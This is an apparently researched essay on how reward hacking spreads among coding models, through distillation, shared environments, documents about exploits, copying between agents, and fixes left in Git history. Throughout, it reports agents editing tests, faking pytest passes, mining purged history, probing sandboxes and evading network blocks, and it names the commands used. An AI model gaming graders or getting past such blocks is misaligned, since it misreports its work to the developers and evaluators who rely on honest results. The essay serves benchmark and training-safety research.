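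*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher for command-line tasks. It also reports an experiment with keeping only trajectories that passed the tests, the kind of filter that let o4-mini's hacks through.

Teacher outputs can also spread through ready-made datasets. *Motif 3* (2026) drew most of its fine-tuning data from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections, including examples of agents at work. A hack that got past NVIDIA's checks could end up in the training data of every developer who used the same collection. There is no evidence that this happened with Motif 3.

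In the largest reported case, Anthropic accuses three competitors, the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Even if Anthropic's figures are right, they don't show that the exchanges contained any reward hacking.

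In ImpossibleBench, Claude and Qwen3-Coder both mostly edited the tests. Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Coder, is not among the three labs Anthropic accused, so the accusations are not evidence that Qwen3-Coder got this habit from Claude.

None of these documents shows OpenAI and Anthropic training on each other's outputs, so distillation is a poor explanation for why o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both hacked rewards. It is still a plausible source of hacking in later open models.

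### How one environment can reach many labs

Environments and distillation can also combine, because successful RL trajectories are a convenient source of fine-tuning data. Barber and Denain report that labs train models on these trajectories in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and final training.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes this in detail for an open model that Meta distilled from its larger Muse Spark. Meta collected trajectories from multiple RL runs of Muse Spark, kept those whose reward exceeded a threshold, and favoured later ones because Muse Spark was more developed by then. If a teacher model had learned a hack, this selection would favour it, because successful hacks score well and become more frequent as RL continues. The cleaning steps Meta lists removed grader outputs, malformed tool calls and clues to the teacher's identity, among other things, but they don't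 include a check for hacks. There is no sign, however, that Muse Spark's trajectories contained hacks.

Meta did this with its own models, but the process would work equally well between companies. Suppose lab A buys a leap-day environment whose grader runs the test files with any edits the model has made. Lab A's model learns to rewrite the failing test, and the lab publishes the model's successful trajectories. Labs B and C fine-tune on them, then run RL in environments they built themselves, some of which also have editable tests. All three labs' models now rewrite tests, but only lab A owned the leap-day environment, so someone comparing the labs' purchases would find nothing in common.

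In this case the shared-source explanation would be right about where the habit began but not about how it spread. A hack learned from a shared environment could also be mistaken for one learned from a teacher model, since several developers use the same public datasets both for RL and for collecting teacher trajectories. The form of a student's hack might not show which source it came from.

Careful filtering stopped the habit from being passed on in Countdown-Code, but *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it always will. The researchers trained a Llama model to prefer deleting things, such as files and user accounts, when milder options were available. This teacher then produced 400 trajectories on harmless tasks like listing directories. The researchers removed every trajectory that contained a deletion-related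 word or tool and trained a student on the rest.

The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. Individual training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. The average also rose when the teacher was a Llama model and the student was from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the effect does not require a common ancestor. Dang and colleagues also saw a rise with a control teacher that had learned only reversible actions, so part of the increase came from distillation in general. When students could investigate before acting, that part disappeared, but the part specific to deletion remained.

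Deletion isn't reward hacking, and the researchers had trained a strong bias into this teacher, whereas o4-mini hacked only occasionally. In the one direct test with reward hacking, removing the visible hacks was enough to stop the habit from being passed on.

### Learning from text about hacking

Models can also learn about exploits from descriptions, without seeing a trajectory that contains one. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic in which Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two collections of synthetic documents, one describing Claude as often hacking rewards and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither collection contains a worked example of reward hacking.

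They continued training several base models on one collection or the other, then gave them leading requests, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. The largest model's hacking rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with training on the first collection and fell to 3.5% with training on the second. But "hacking" here included exaggerating the phone's features, which is much milder than tampering with a grader.

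The test closest to coding exploits showed each model a grading program with a function it could overwrite and comments describing the weakness. A model trained on the documents about hacking tried to overwrite the function in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither collection. In the test-overwriting testbed with Qwen3-4B, a starting rate of 0.09% was enough for RL to make the exploit common. However, when Hu and colleagues followed the documents with more realistic training, overwriting fell to zero or close to it. Text might matter most if a model goes into hackable RL before other training has removed the text's effects.

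Ordinary fine-tuning may also hide the effects without removing them. In a further experiment, models that were trained on the documents and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way initially showed little reasoning about how to maximise reward. After RL in a toy environment that encouraged hacking, the models trained on documents about Claude reward hacking reasoned this way substantially more than the others.

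Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used documents that explain specific exploits. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they trained four models on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts covering three ways to fool the Python testing tool pytest:

- returning an object that compares equal to everything;
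- ending the program with a success code before the tests can fail;
- adding a configuration file, `conftest.py`, that makes pytest report failures as passes.

The models learned about the exploits from the documents but mostly didn't become more inclined to use them. The researchers then trained the models with RL on programming problems where all three exploits worked. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, while neither of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models did. The GPT-OSS models were capable of learning to hack, since all four models did so when the researchers described the exploits in the prompt, even with an instruction not to use them.

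By contrast, after training on worked examples in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, the smaller of these GPT-OSS models hacked without being told to. Training on examples may lead a model to cheat unprompted, while training on descriptions may only teach it how to cheat. However, the two projects also used different problems and different training.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) covers the same three exploits. Researchers at Meta and Duke University trained four models from Alibaba, Google and Meta on about 47,000 documents that described the exploits and condemned them as misaligned. They then gave the models ordinary instruction tuning, with mentions of the exploits removed from the data, followed by RL on hard programming problems. All four models learned to hack, including Llama 3.1 8B, which had resisted in Countdown-Code.

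The condemnation evidently didn't prevent hacking, and the models still learned how to hack from the documents. In the two models where the researchers tested the documents and RL separately, neither alone produced many submissions that passed the faulty grader at all. Wu and Tang's models overwrote a test function without such documents, but writing test functions is an ordinary part of coding. A model may be much less likely to stumble on writing a configuration file that falsifies pytest's reports, because that isn't something coders ordinarily do.

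The models also settled on different exploits, despite having the same documents, problems and RL settings. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly ended the program early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added the configuration file. If this holds for larger models, labs could share both an environment and text describing its weaknesses and still end up with models that favor different exploits.

These studies trained models on large amounts of text about hacking, with no other material mixed in. Real accounts of cheating make up a tiny share of a frontier model's training data, so their effect is probably smaller. An account also can't influence models trained before it was published, so METR's description of o3's exploits could have affected later models but not o3 itself.

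### Spread between agents at work

Hacks can spread between models without any retraining. In the second part of the Meta and Duke study, target models that hadn't been through the hacking model's training each saw three, five or ten of its submissions to other problems, with a note that these had passed the grader. Each target model then wrote a solution to a new problem. The table gives the percentage of each target model's submissions that were confirmed hacks when the hacking model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

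| Target model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Hacking rates were generally lower when Gemma was the source. The researchers suggest this is because a configuration file looks like reusable test equipment, while Gemma's bare command to end the program is plainly unrelated to the problem. GPT-5.5's low rates also depended on the set-up. In cases where its first attempt failed and it received the test output, it went on to hack 14.5% of the time with three examples and 24.9% with ten.

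The hack could also pass through plain language. When the Qwen model wrote plans for other models to implement, each of those models produced some hacks. Llama 3.3 70B did so on 41% of problems when the planner could revise its plan after each failure. Hacks were almost absent when the planner was honest.

The researchers then removed the original hacker and let each agent learn from the previous agent's passing submissions. Their analysis gives a condition for the hack to spread. Let x be the small share of hacks among the submissions in circulation. An agent that sees k of them has a chance of about kx of seeing one hack. If seeing one leads it to hack with probability θ, then a share kxθ of its attempts are new hacks. Honest solutions pass at a rate u. The share of hacks in the next round is therefore about

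x × kθ/u.

Hacks spread if kθ/u is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With five examples (k) and a 10% chance of copying a hack (θ), kθ/u is 2 when honest attempts succeed 25% of the time (u), but only about 0.6 when they succeed 80% of the time. Hard problems produce few honest solutions, so hacks make up a larger share of the examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacks increased along some chains of hard problems, and its code comments contained more frequent and more persuasive justifications for them at each step.

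This copying lasts only while the examples are in the model's context. It could become permanent if a developer fine-tuned a model on the resulting trajectories, because the hacked submissions pass the grader and an outcome filter would keep them. Data recorded as one company's model output could then contain an exploit that the model had copied from another company's model.

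## A test case: answers left in repository history

Many coding environments contained the later fix, which models were supposed to write themselves, in their own version history, and models from several developers looked it up there. This exploit is documented well enough to trace from the original mistake through the repair and afterward. Because the same flaw appeared in so many places, it is a natural test of the shared-source explanation.

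### How a reset repository keeps the fix

According to Epoch AI, a model in SWE-bench Verified receives what a maintainer would see before the fix. The fix had not been written at that point, so a maintainer could not have looked it up, but a model often can because of the way the version-control system Git stores a project.

Each Git commit contains a pointer to the commit before it. A branch or a tag is a name attached to one commit. Suppose the date library's maintainers fixed the leap-day crash in March, and an engineer copies the project in September to build the training task. The copy contains every commit up to September. The engineer then moves the working branch back to the last commit before the fix. This restores the old files, but Git doesn't delete the later commits. Other names in the copy, such as a release tag or Git's record of where GitHub's main branch was, still lead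 to them.

After the reset, `git log` starts at the current commit and works backwards, so it lists no later commits and the repository seems free of leaked answers. `git log --all` starts from every branch and tag. A model can search its output for "February", find the maintainers' commit, and print the change with `git show`. This takes two commands, while an honest repair might take dozens.

Deleting the branch and tag names doesn't delete the commits, which stay in storage until Git's clean-up routine discards them. Until then, `git fsck --lost-found` can list the ones that no name leads to. To remove the answers fully, an engineer has to delete the later branches and tags, disconnect the copy from GitHub, and purge the orphaned commits, and it is easy to miss a step.

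### From SWE-bench to other benchmarks

SWE-bench's maintainers had tried to remove later history from their tasks, but in 2025 users showed that the attempt had failed and that agents were finding the fixes. The maintainers then removed future commits from the benchmark's images, the packaged file systems in which the tasks run. They did further clean-up in early 2026, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding company Cursor.

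Members of the SWE-bench team said in 2025 that only recent models had begun to use the loophole, and only on a small fraction of tasks. The benchmark had been public for about two years by then.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that its authors and their colleagues at the AI company Poolside found the same flaw in other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What remained in the repositories |
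|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Commits after the starting point (first reported in 2025) |
| Multi-SWE-bench | Commits after the starting point |
| SWE-PolyBench | Nothing in the published images, but the code for building them still produced the leak |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Tags that may lead to the fix, although its builders had removed the other branches |

These benchmarks contain different tasks, but their builders prepared them in much the same way.

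Repairs have spread more slowly than the flaw did. Anyone who builds SWE-PolyBench's images from the published code reintroduces the leak. Poolside sent corrections to the teams behind SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench, and also had to send them to Harbor, because that harness runs both benchmarks through its own adapters. Cursor was still using images from before SWE-bench's repair when it ran its tests.

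Agents can also find answers outside version history. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a blog post on inflated agent scores, Vaughan (2026) lists files on disk, the network, and task metadata as other sources. Broader audits such as BenchJack likewise found many kinds of weakness.

### What training did with the leak

Several developers have described how a leak in a training environment can teach a model to look for answers.

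Xiaomi tested this directly for the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* by training Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with RL in images that still had the flaw and counting keywords such as `git log --all` in its trajectories. Xiaomi presents the counts as evidence that the model tended to earn rewards by looking at future commits. The counts are a rough measure, because they include searches that found nothing useful and miss lookups that used other commands.

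Poolside found the leak after its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% over one weekend during an RL run, to about 64%. The result was suspicious because it would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models, while its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. In one trajectory, the model searched the project's entire history for the name of the function it was meant to fix. It found a promising commit, checked which files the commit changed, and printed the whole change.

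Running a benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, so Laguna must have learned this behavior elsewhere, though Adams and colleagues do not report where. Laguna's training environments may have had the same leak, or it may have learned on other tasks to look for existing solutions.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, give the clearest figures on how much of the reward can come from leaked answers. The team, from Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B on a mixture of tasks. On bug fixes, models used `git show` to retrieve the answer. On CodeWorld tasks, which require writing a whole feature, models found copies of the finished code in build folders, package archives and caches. In one early run, they did this in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories and 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

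Given those two figures, at most 29% of the trajectories could have earned a reward, and at most 16% could have earned one without copying an answer. Passes without copying were rare, as expected on tasks this hard. In a separate screening, another Qwen model failed all eight attempts on 83% of the tasks.

CodeWorld also shows how a leak can pass from one environment to another. Zhang and colleagues made it by adapting the process used to build the benchmark FeatureBench, which some of them had worked on. Models found leftover copies of the answer in FeatureBench too. For most other leaky environments, nobody has documented whether the builders copied a flawed procedure or made the mistake themselves.

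According to Vaughan's account of Z.ai's technical report, the company had a related problem with GLM-5.2, which learned during RL to read protected files and probe hidden tests. Z.ai responded with a filter that combined fixed rules with a model judge. Vaughan adds that the behaviour persisted when the model ran on the unmodified SWE-Bench Pro.

### What agents did after the repair

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* provides the best evidence that removing the history leak did not stop the lookups, which suggests that the leak was not their only cause.

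Alibaba's Qwen Team knew about the SWE-bench flaw and applied the standard protections, removing branches, tags and the stored link to GitHub. In the later stages of RL, the agents found other ways to reach the fix. Some reconnected the repository to GitHub with `git remote add`, while others made a fresh copy of the project with `git clone` or downloaded what they needed with `curl`. The team had not seen anyone report this behavior before.

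Agents need network access to install packages and read documentation, so the team kept it and added a rule to the harness. If a command contained both a link to a repository and a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, the harness blocked it and told the agent why. After inspecting trajectories by hand, the team concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated reward hacking. With the rule in place, the average attempt also grew from 50 turns to 130 during training, which the team takes as a sign that the model was learning to work on longer problems.

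But the rule is narrow and would miss one of Poolside's examples. After Poolside pruned the history from its images, its agents tried to copy projects from GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they turned to web archives, the code host Bitbucket, and package registries. On a task from the astronomy library Astropy, an agent tried to fetch a published version with `pip download astropy==4.3`. That command contains no repository link and none of the Qwen Team's keywords. It happened to fail, as did some of the other attempts.

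Blocking GitHub also caused practical problems for Poolside. The software that set up the agent and ran the grader needed GitHub to install dependencies, and agents had legitimate reasons to read the source code of other projects there.

Xiaomi went through a similar sequence. It had applied SWE-bench's remedy to its training images for MiMo-V2-Flash and reported no hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that in early experiments for the next series, the model again tended to hack. All five hacking patterns the paper illustrates use the network. On a task from the testing tool pytest, for example, the model installed a later pytest release that already contained the fix and read its source code.

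Xiaomi then had a separate AI agent attack the environments before training. The agent found many exploits that the team had never seen during training and that its clean-up had missed. After the team blocked these, the agent found more on a second run. The team repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

Even then, Xiaomi kept checking trajectories during training, and its grader set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed that a solution depended on a leaked answer. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout the final runs. Each training step used about 25,000 trajectories, so a rate just under 2% would mean several hundred confirmed hacks per step. The count excludes hacks that the grader failed to confirm.

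The result from Alibaba's Qwen Team is better evidence about the effects of training than Poolside's, because new routes to the answers appeared as RL continued. Poolside saw its later hacks mainly while evaluating models, so the models may already have had a habit of looking for answers and applied it to whatever source was still open.

### How much the answers were worth

Cursor measured scores with both the history and the web closed off. It also had a model audit 731 trajectories in which Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, attempted SWE-Bench Pro. Without seeing which attempts had passed, the auditor judged that Opus had found the fix on the public web in 57% of trajectories and in the Git history in 9%. Among the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

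Jain then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness. It deleted each project's history, started a new repository with a single commit, and restored the original history only for scoring. It also blocked internet access except to an approved list of package registries.

| Model | Benchmark | Usual harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
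| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

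Closing the leaks lowered Opus 4.8's score by only 14 points, although 63% of its passing attempts had used a retrieved fix. With 87.1% of attempts passing, retrieval was involved in passing about 55% of all tasks. The model could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

This estimate is rough and has errors in both directions. The strict harness still allowed package registries, where a model might find a later version of the same project. Blocking the internet also removed documentation that an honest attempt might have used. But if the estimate is approximately right, difficulty alone can't explain the lookups. A model may learn to look up answers partly because honest attempts rarely earn reward, and then keep doing it on tasks it could have solved without help.

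The models also responded very differently to the same loopholes. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark, while Opus 4.8, a later model from the same company, lost 14 points on one and 9 on the other. Jain found generally smaller gaps for the GPT models and no comparable increase from one version to the next. All of these models could retrieve the leaked answers, so something about the models must explain which ones did.

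Cursor also saw more attempts to hack when it prompted the model to keep working without stopping. Sometimes the environment revealed that a fix already existed. In a task about a bug in jq, a tool for processing data, an agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine. The bug didn't appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent worked out that someone had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution.

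### Telling models not to look

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tested both closing the leak and instructing the model not to look for answers. Closing the leak removes the opportunity, while the instruction can show whether the model would still look when it knows it isn't supposed to.

The researchers purged later commits and tags from the repositories, then had three open-weight models attempt the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual. They switched the network on or off, and used the harness's ordinary prompt with or without an added instruction to write an original solution. Each model attempted every task three times under each condition. The added instruction listed forbidden sources, including the original project, later commits and the model's own memory of the code, and warned that a solution would be discarded if the model broke these rules.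 A panel of three models decided by majority vote whether each trajectory contained an attempted shortcut.

| Model | Condition | Attempted a shortcut | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Network on | 60.7% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Network off | 58.7% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Network on, with instruction | 14.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Network on | 84.7% | 87.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Network off | 83.3% | 75.1% |
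| GLM-5.3-Flash | Network on, with instruction | 9.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Network on | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Network off | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Network on, with instruction | 13.8% | 76.9% |

Cutting off the network lowered the pass rates by 9 to 13 points but hardly changed how often the models tried to take shortcuts. Some kept searching the purged history, without success. The panel also judged that code recalled from memory had helped in 23–34% of trajectories with the network off, compared with 13–21% with it on. The instruction lowered the pass rates by a similar amount and made shortcut attempts much rarer, even though the answers were still online.

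The instruction probably worked less well than the table suggests, because the panel seems to have missed many shortcuts. Its three models were the same three that the researchers were testing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's trajectories from the condition with the network on and the instruction added, and found successful shortcuts in 33, while the panel found them in 10. The sample favoured tasks whose results had varied between conditions, so 33% isn't an estimate of the overall rate.

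Poolside tried a shorter instruction on a checkpoint especially prone to hacking, telling it not to copy online solutions or look in other branches, tags or logs. In early tests, this reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Adams and colleagues also think that specifying in the prompt what counts as cheating makes it fair for a developer to penalise the model for it.

Without such a rule, it can be hard to tell whether looking up a solution is cheating. One task required an agent to reproduce a program that renders a three-dimensional scene. While searching for similar problems, the agent found a small renderer on its author's website that had inspired the task but was not a direct copy of it. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating outright, because recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is a useful engineering skill. Programmers often look up old commits and published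 code, so these lookups, like the test functions in Wu and Tang's experiment, may start as ordinary practice.

METR had found that asking o3 not to hack made little difference. The results may differ because of the wording, since Ludwig and colleagues named specific sources and threatened to discard the solution. They may also differ because of the exploit, since searching the web could reasonably seem allowed until someone forbids it, while overwriting a scoring function is harder to mistake for acceptable behavior.

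### A shared recipe or a common pressure

The history leak is the best-documented case of environments from different builders sharing a flaw. Models from developers with no tasks in common could all learn to run `git log --all` to find the answers, because engineers prepared the tasks in the same way. Xiaomi's use of SWE-bench's fix is consistent with this explanation, and CodeWorld, which descends from FeatureBench, shows that builders do reuse procedures that leave answers behind.

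However, a builder who had never seen SWE-bench's code could easily make the same mistake, because Git keeps later commits after a reset unless someone removes them. The leftover tags in SWE-bench Multilingual are a more distinctive error. If a lab's private environments had their branches removed and exactly those tags left in, that would suggest a copied script, but nobody has published such a comparison.

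The leak also existed for some time before the SWE-bench team saw models exploiting it, so a shared flaw was not enough to produce the behaviour. Older models may have lacked the skill, or the kind of training that rewards such searches, but the available evidence doesn't show which.

The evidence from after the repairs favours convergent pressure. Agents trained by Alibaba, Poolside and Xiaomi all turned to published copies of the fix. Jain found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 used the web far more often than the history, and Adams and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for the solution to a task about the game *Zork*. The answers to the repository tasks were online because the tasks came from public projects with published fixes, and any lab that uses such projects faces the same problem. No environment builder had accidentally put these answers or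 the *Zork* solution online.

The shared-source explanation could still hold if the models had learned from leaky repositories that an answer was usually available and kept looking for one. The Qwen Team's run only partly rules this out. New routes emerged during RL even though the standard protections were in place, but the model had already trained on trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-480B, the teacher that Tao and colleagues caught looking through repository history in their own project. The Qwen Team's listed filters removed failed attempts and malformed commands, so they would not have caught a successful lookup. The model may have inherited the idea of searching for the fix and then learned new places to search during RL.

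Inheritance also makes some of the other cases less independent than they look. Xiaomi's experiment with unrepaired images and Maco-RL both used Alibaba's Qwen models. If those models already tended to look for existing fixes, the two teams may have amplified the same tendency. Poolside's Laguna and Xiaomi's own MiMo are better evidence that the behaviour can arise in different model families, although either could have learned it from another model's outputs.

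Builders can correct a faulty recipe once and share the correction, but they can't withdraw fixes that open-source projects have already published. As long as they train on those projects with the network open, they have to stop rewarding solutions that a model has looked up. For evaluation, Jain suggests using private repositories instead, since they have no public fix to find.

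## Do models look for answers that are not there?

If models learned from leaky repositories that the answer is usually available, they should also look for it in repositories that don't contain it. Suppose an engineer has purged the later commits from the leap-day task and cut off network access. A model might still run `git log --all`, then `git fsck`, then try to download the date library from GitHub, and find nothing.

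That failed search is more informative than a successful one would be, because a model that finds the fix may have come across it while reading the history for legitimate reasons. The sealed task contained no fix to find, so no search could lead to a reward, and the model can't have learned to search from that environment. It must have already had a habit of searching or expected an answer to be there.

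### Twenty sealed tasks

Gui ran a test of this kind in *Coding or Cheating?*, published in November 2026. While building environments for coding agents, Gui had read models' trajectories on hard tasks and noticed that the models were searching the version history for a future commit with the fix.

The test used 20 tasks from a private collection: ten from the Linux kernel, five from the video software FFmpeg and five from the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed later commits, pruned the leftover objects from Git's storage and blocked the network. The machine had no other copies of the source code. The models could read files but not change them, and had to propose a fix from analysis alone.

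Eight models from five Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax) attempted each task three times in the same harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the same as a baseline. Gui sorted their searches into three tiers:

- **Future mining:** looking for later commits on other branches, or requesting the fix from the project's website.
- **Hidden recovery:** reading Git's raw storage for commits that no branch or tag leads to.
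- **Out-of-repository scan:** searching the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox.

The table covers nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. It leaves out the tenth, a build failure, because fixing a build failure involves inspecting installed packages. A task counts if the model searched in at least one of its three runs.

| Model | Tasks with any search | Tasks with hidden recovery | Tasks with a scan outside the repository |
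|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 20 tasks, Gui recorded only that Opus 4.8 looked at installed packages during the build failure, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

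More models searched on harder tasks. Gui measures difficulty by how much a task's reward varies between attempts. Two of the eight Chinese models searched on a task with a standard deviation of 0.70, three on one with 0.80, six on one with 0.85 and seven on one with 1.03. The measure is imperfect, because the reward varies as little on an impossible task as on a trivial one. But the two tasks on which no model searched were clearly easy. One was to correct an email address in a copyright notice, and the other was to add a file-type label for an image format.

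The models also used similar commands. On one LLVM task, models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and MiniMax all ran `git fsck`. According to Gui, models typically start honestly, turn to the Git history when they get stuck, and then search in more obscure places. The order varies, though. In one trajectory Gui prints, DeepSeek's model searched the disk before it looked for later commits. In another, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug and searched the web first. When that failed, it checked for other branches, then worked out a fix from the code.

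Gui concludes that the searching is a "learned shortcut", which the models picked up in RL environments that leaked answers and kept using when the leak was gone.

### o3 and the missing contest answers

METR had drawn a similar but more tentative inference about OpenAI's o3 in 2025. In one RE-Bench task, a model must write a program that generates Rust code to solve programming-contest problems. o3 often assumed the task's files included the answers and wrote code to read them, but the files contained none.

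METR wasn't sure that trying to read non-existent answers is cheating, but it counted these runs as reward hacking because it seemed that o3 might have learned the behaviour from reward hacking in training. METR counted 12 of the 28 runs on this task as hacks, which also includes runs in which o3 replaced the scoring function.

In one respect this is stronger evidence than Gui's. DeepSeek's model raised the possibility that a fix had survived, which is a reasonable guess about a copied repository. o3 acted on a specific false assumption about the files. That assumption is easier to explain if o3 was trained on similar tasks whose files did contain answers. But o3 could also have learned it from ordinary text, because public collections of contest problems often include accepted solutions.

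### More searches that found nothing

Gui's result also holds with a different harness and different tasks. Ludwig and colleagues, who found that telling models not to look for answers sharply reduced shortcuts on SWE-bench Multilingual, ran the same experiment on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks. With the network off, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted a shortcut in 56.6% of runs and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in 73.5%. The panel of judges found no successful shortcut by either model.

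DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted a shortcut in 86.7% of runs under the same conditions, and the judges decided that 24% of its runs had succeeded. This model may have had some of the answers, since the judges also count code recalled from memory.

The one-paragraph instruction largely stopped the searches, reducing attempts to 0.9% for GLM, 3.8% for Qwen and 10.3% for DeepSeek, with the network still off. All three models also passed slightly more tasks with the instruction.

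*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports that during work on training, a Qwen-Turbo model searched the repository history for answers in 21% of its attempts, although the team had removed the later commits. Those attempts passed 56.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. The model may have searched more on harder tasks, which would lower the pass rate, but there is no sign that searching helped.

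A useless habit can survive RL because training rewards whole attempts. If a model spends ten commands looking for an existing fix, finds nothing and then repairs the bug itself, the attempt passes, and GRPO makes both the search and the repair more likely. Penalties for hacking may not change this. Xiaomi's grader for *MiMo-V2.6* penalised only confirmed use of an existing answer, so a failed search followed by an honest fix could still earn a reward.

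Xiaomi removed later commits from every coding task it used to train MiMo-V2.6-Flash, isolated the containers from the network and told the model not to retrieve existing solutions. It also trained the model on examples in which MiMo notices that it has started to cheat and returns to the task. The model still searched for answers on three of the nine tasks in the table. If Xiaomi's clean-up worked as described, the habit more likely came from an earlier stage than from the final RL run, since Xiaomi had noticed a tendency to hack in its early experiments.

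### Can leaky training produce such a habit?

Gui observed finished models and did not vary their training, so the study can't show what caused the searching. Two other experiments did vary training, and in both, hacking learned in some environments carried over to others.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of hackable coding environments, without telling the models about the exploits beforehand. In new environments, the trained models tried to hack much more often than the untrained ones, but they generalised only partly. They often tried the first exploit they thought of and didn't explore the environment for other weaknesses. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models had learned a set of particular tricks and some inclination to use them.

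This fits Gui's results fairly well. The models in Gui's study searched persistently, but mostly in places where builders have left answers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found answers in the Git history and in leftover copies of the code in their own training environments. A model that learned exploits in such environments would check the same places elsewhere.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a similar experiment from August 2026, in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. This "Hacker Opus" cheated on other graded tasks but behaved like the regular model when nothing suggested grading. When the researchers added a visible grader and told the model it would be graded, it also did things it otherwise refused to do. Such a habit would stay hidden in ordinary use and reappear whenever a task looked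 like a test. Gui's tasks looked like a test to at least one model.

Both experiments make Gui's explanation more plausible, but they don't show that it is correct for the models Gui tested. Researchers deliberately chose the flawed environments in the experiments, and nobody outside the five companies knows how many leaky tasks their models trained on.

### Other reasons to search

A model could also infer on its own that an answer might be nearby. DeepSeek's trajectory on a Linux task shows this. The model identified the repository as a copy of one in a temporary folder and raised the possibility that the original had later commits. It then reasoned that it was in a benchmark, that "often they clone the repo at base commit", and that the fix might still be there. This accurately describes how history leaks arise, and the explanation was available in public discussions of SWE-bench. The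 temporary folder was also a clue, and such clues can prompt a model to search even in a sealed environment, where the search can't be rewarded.

According to Rogero, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, and went looking for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

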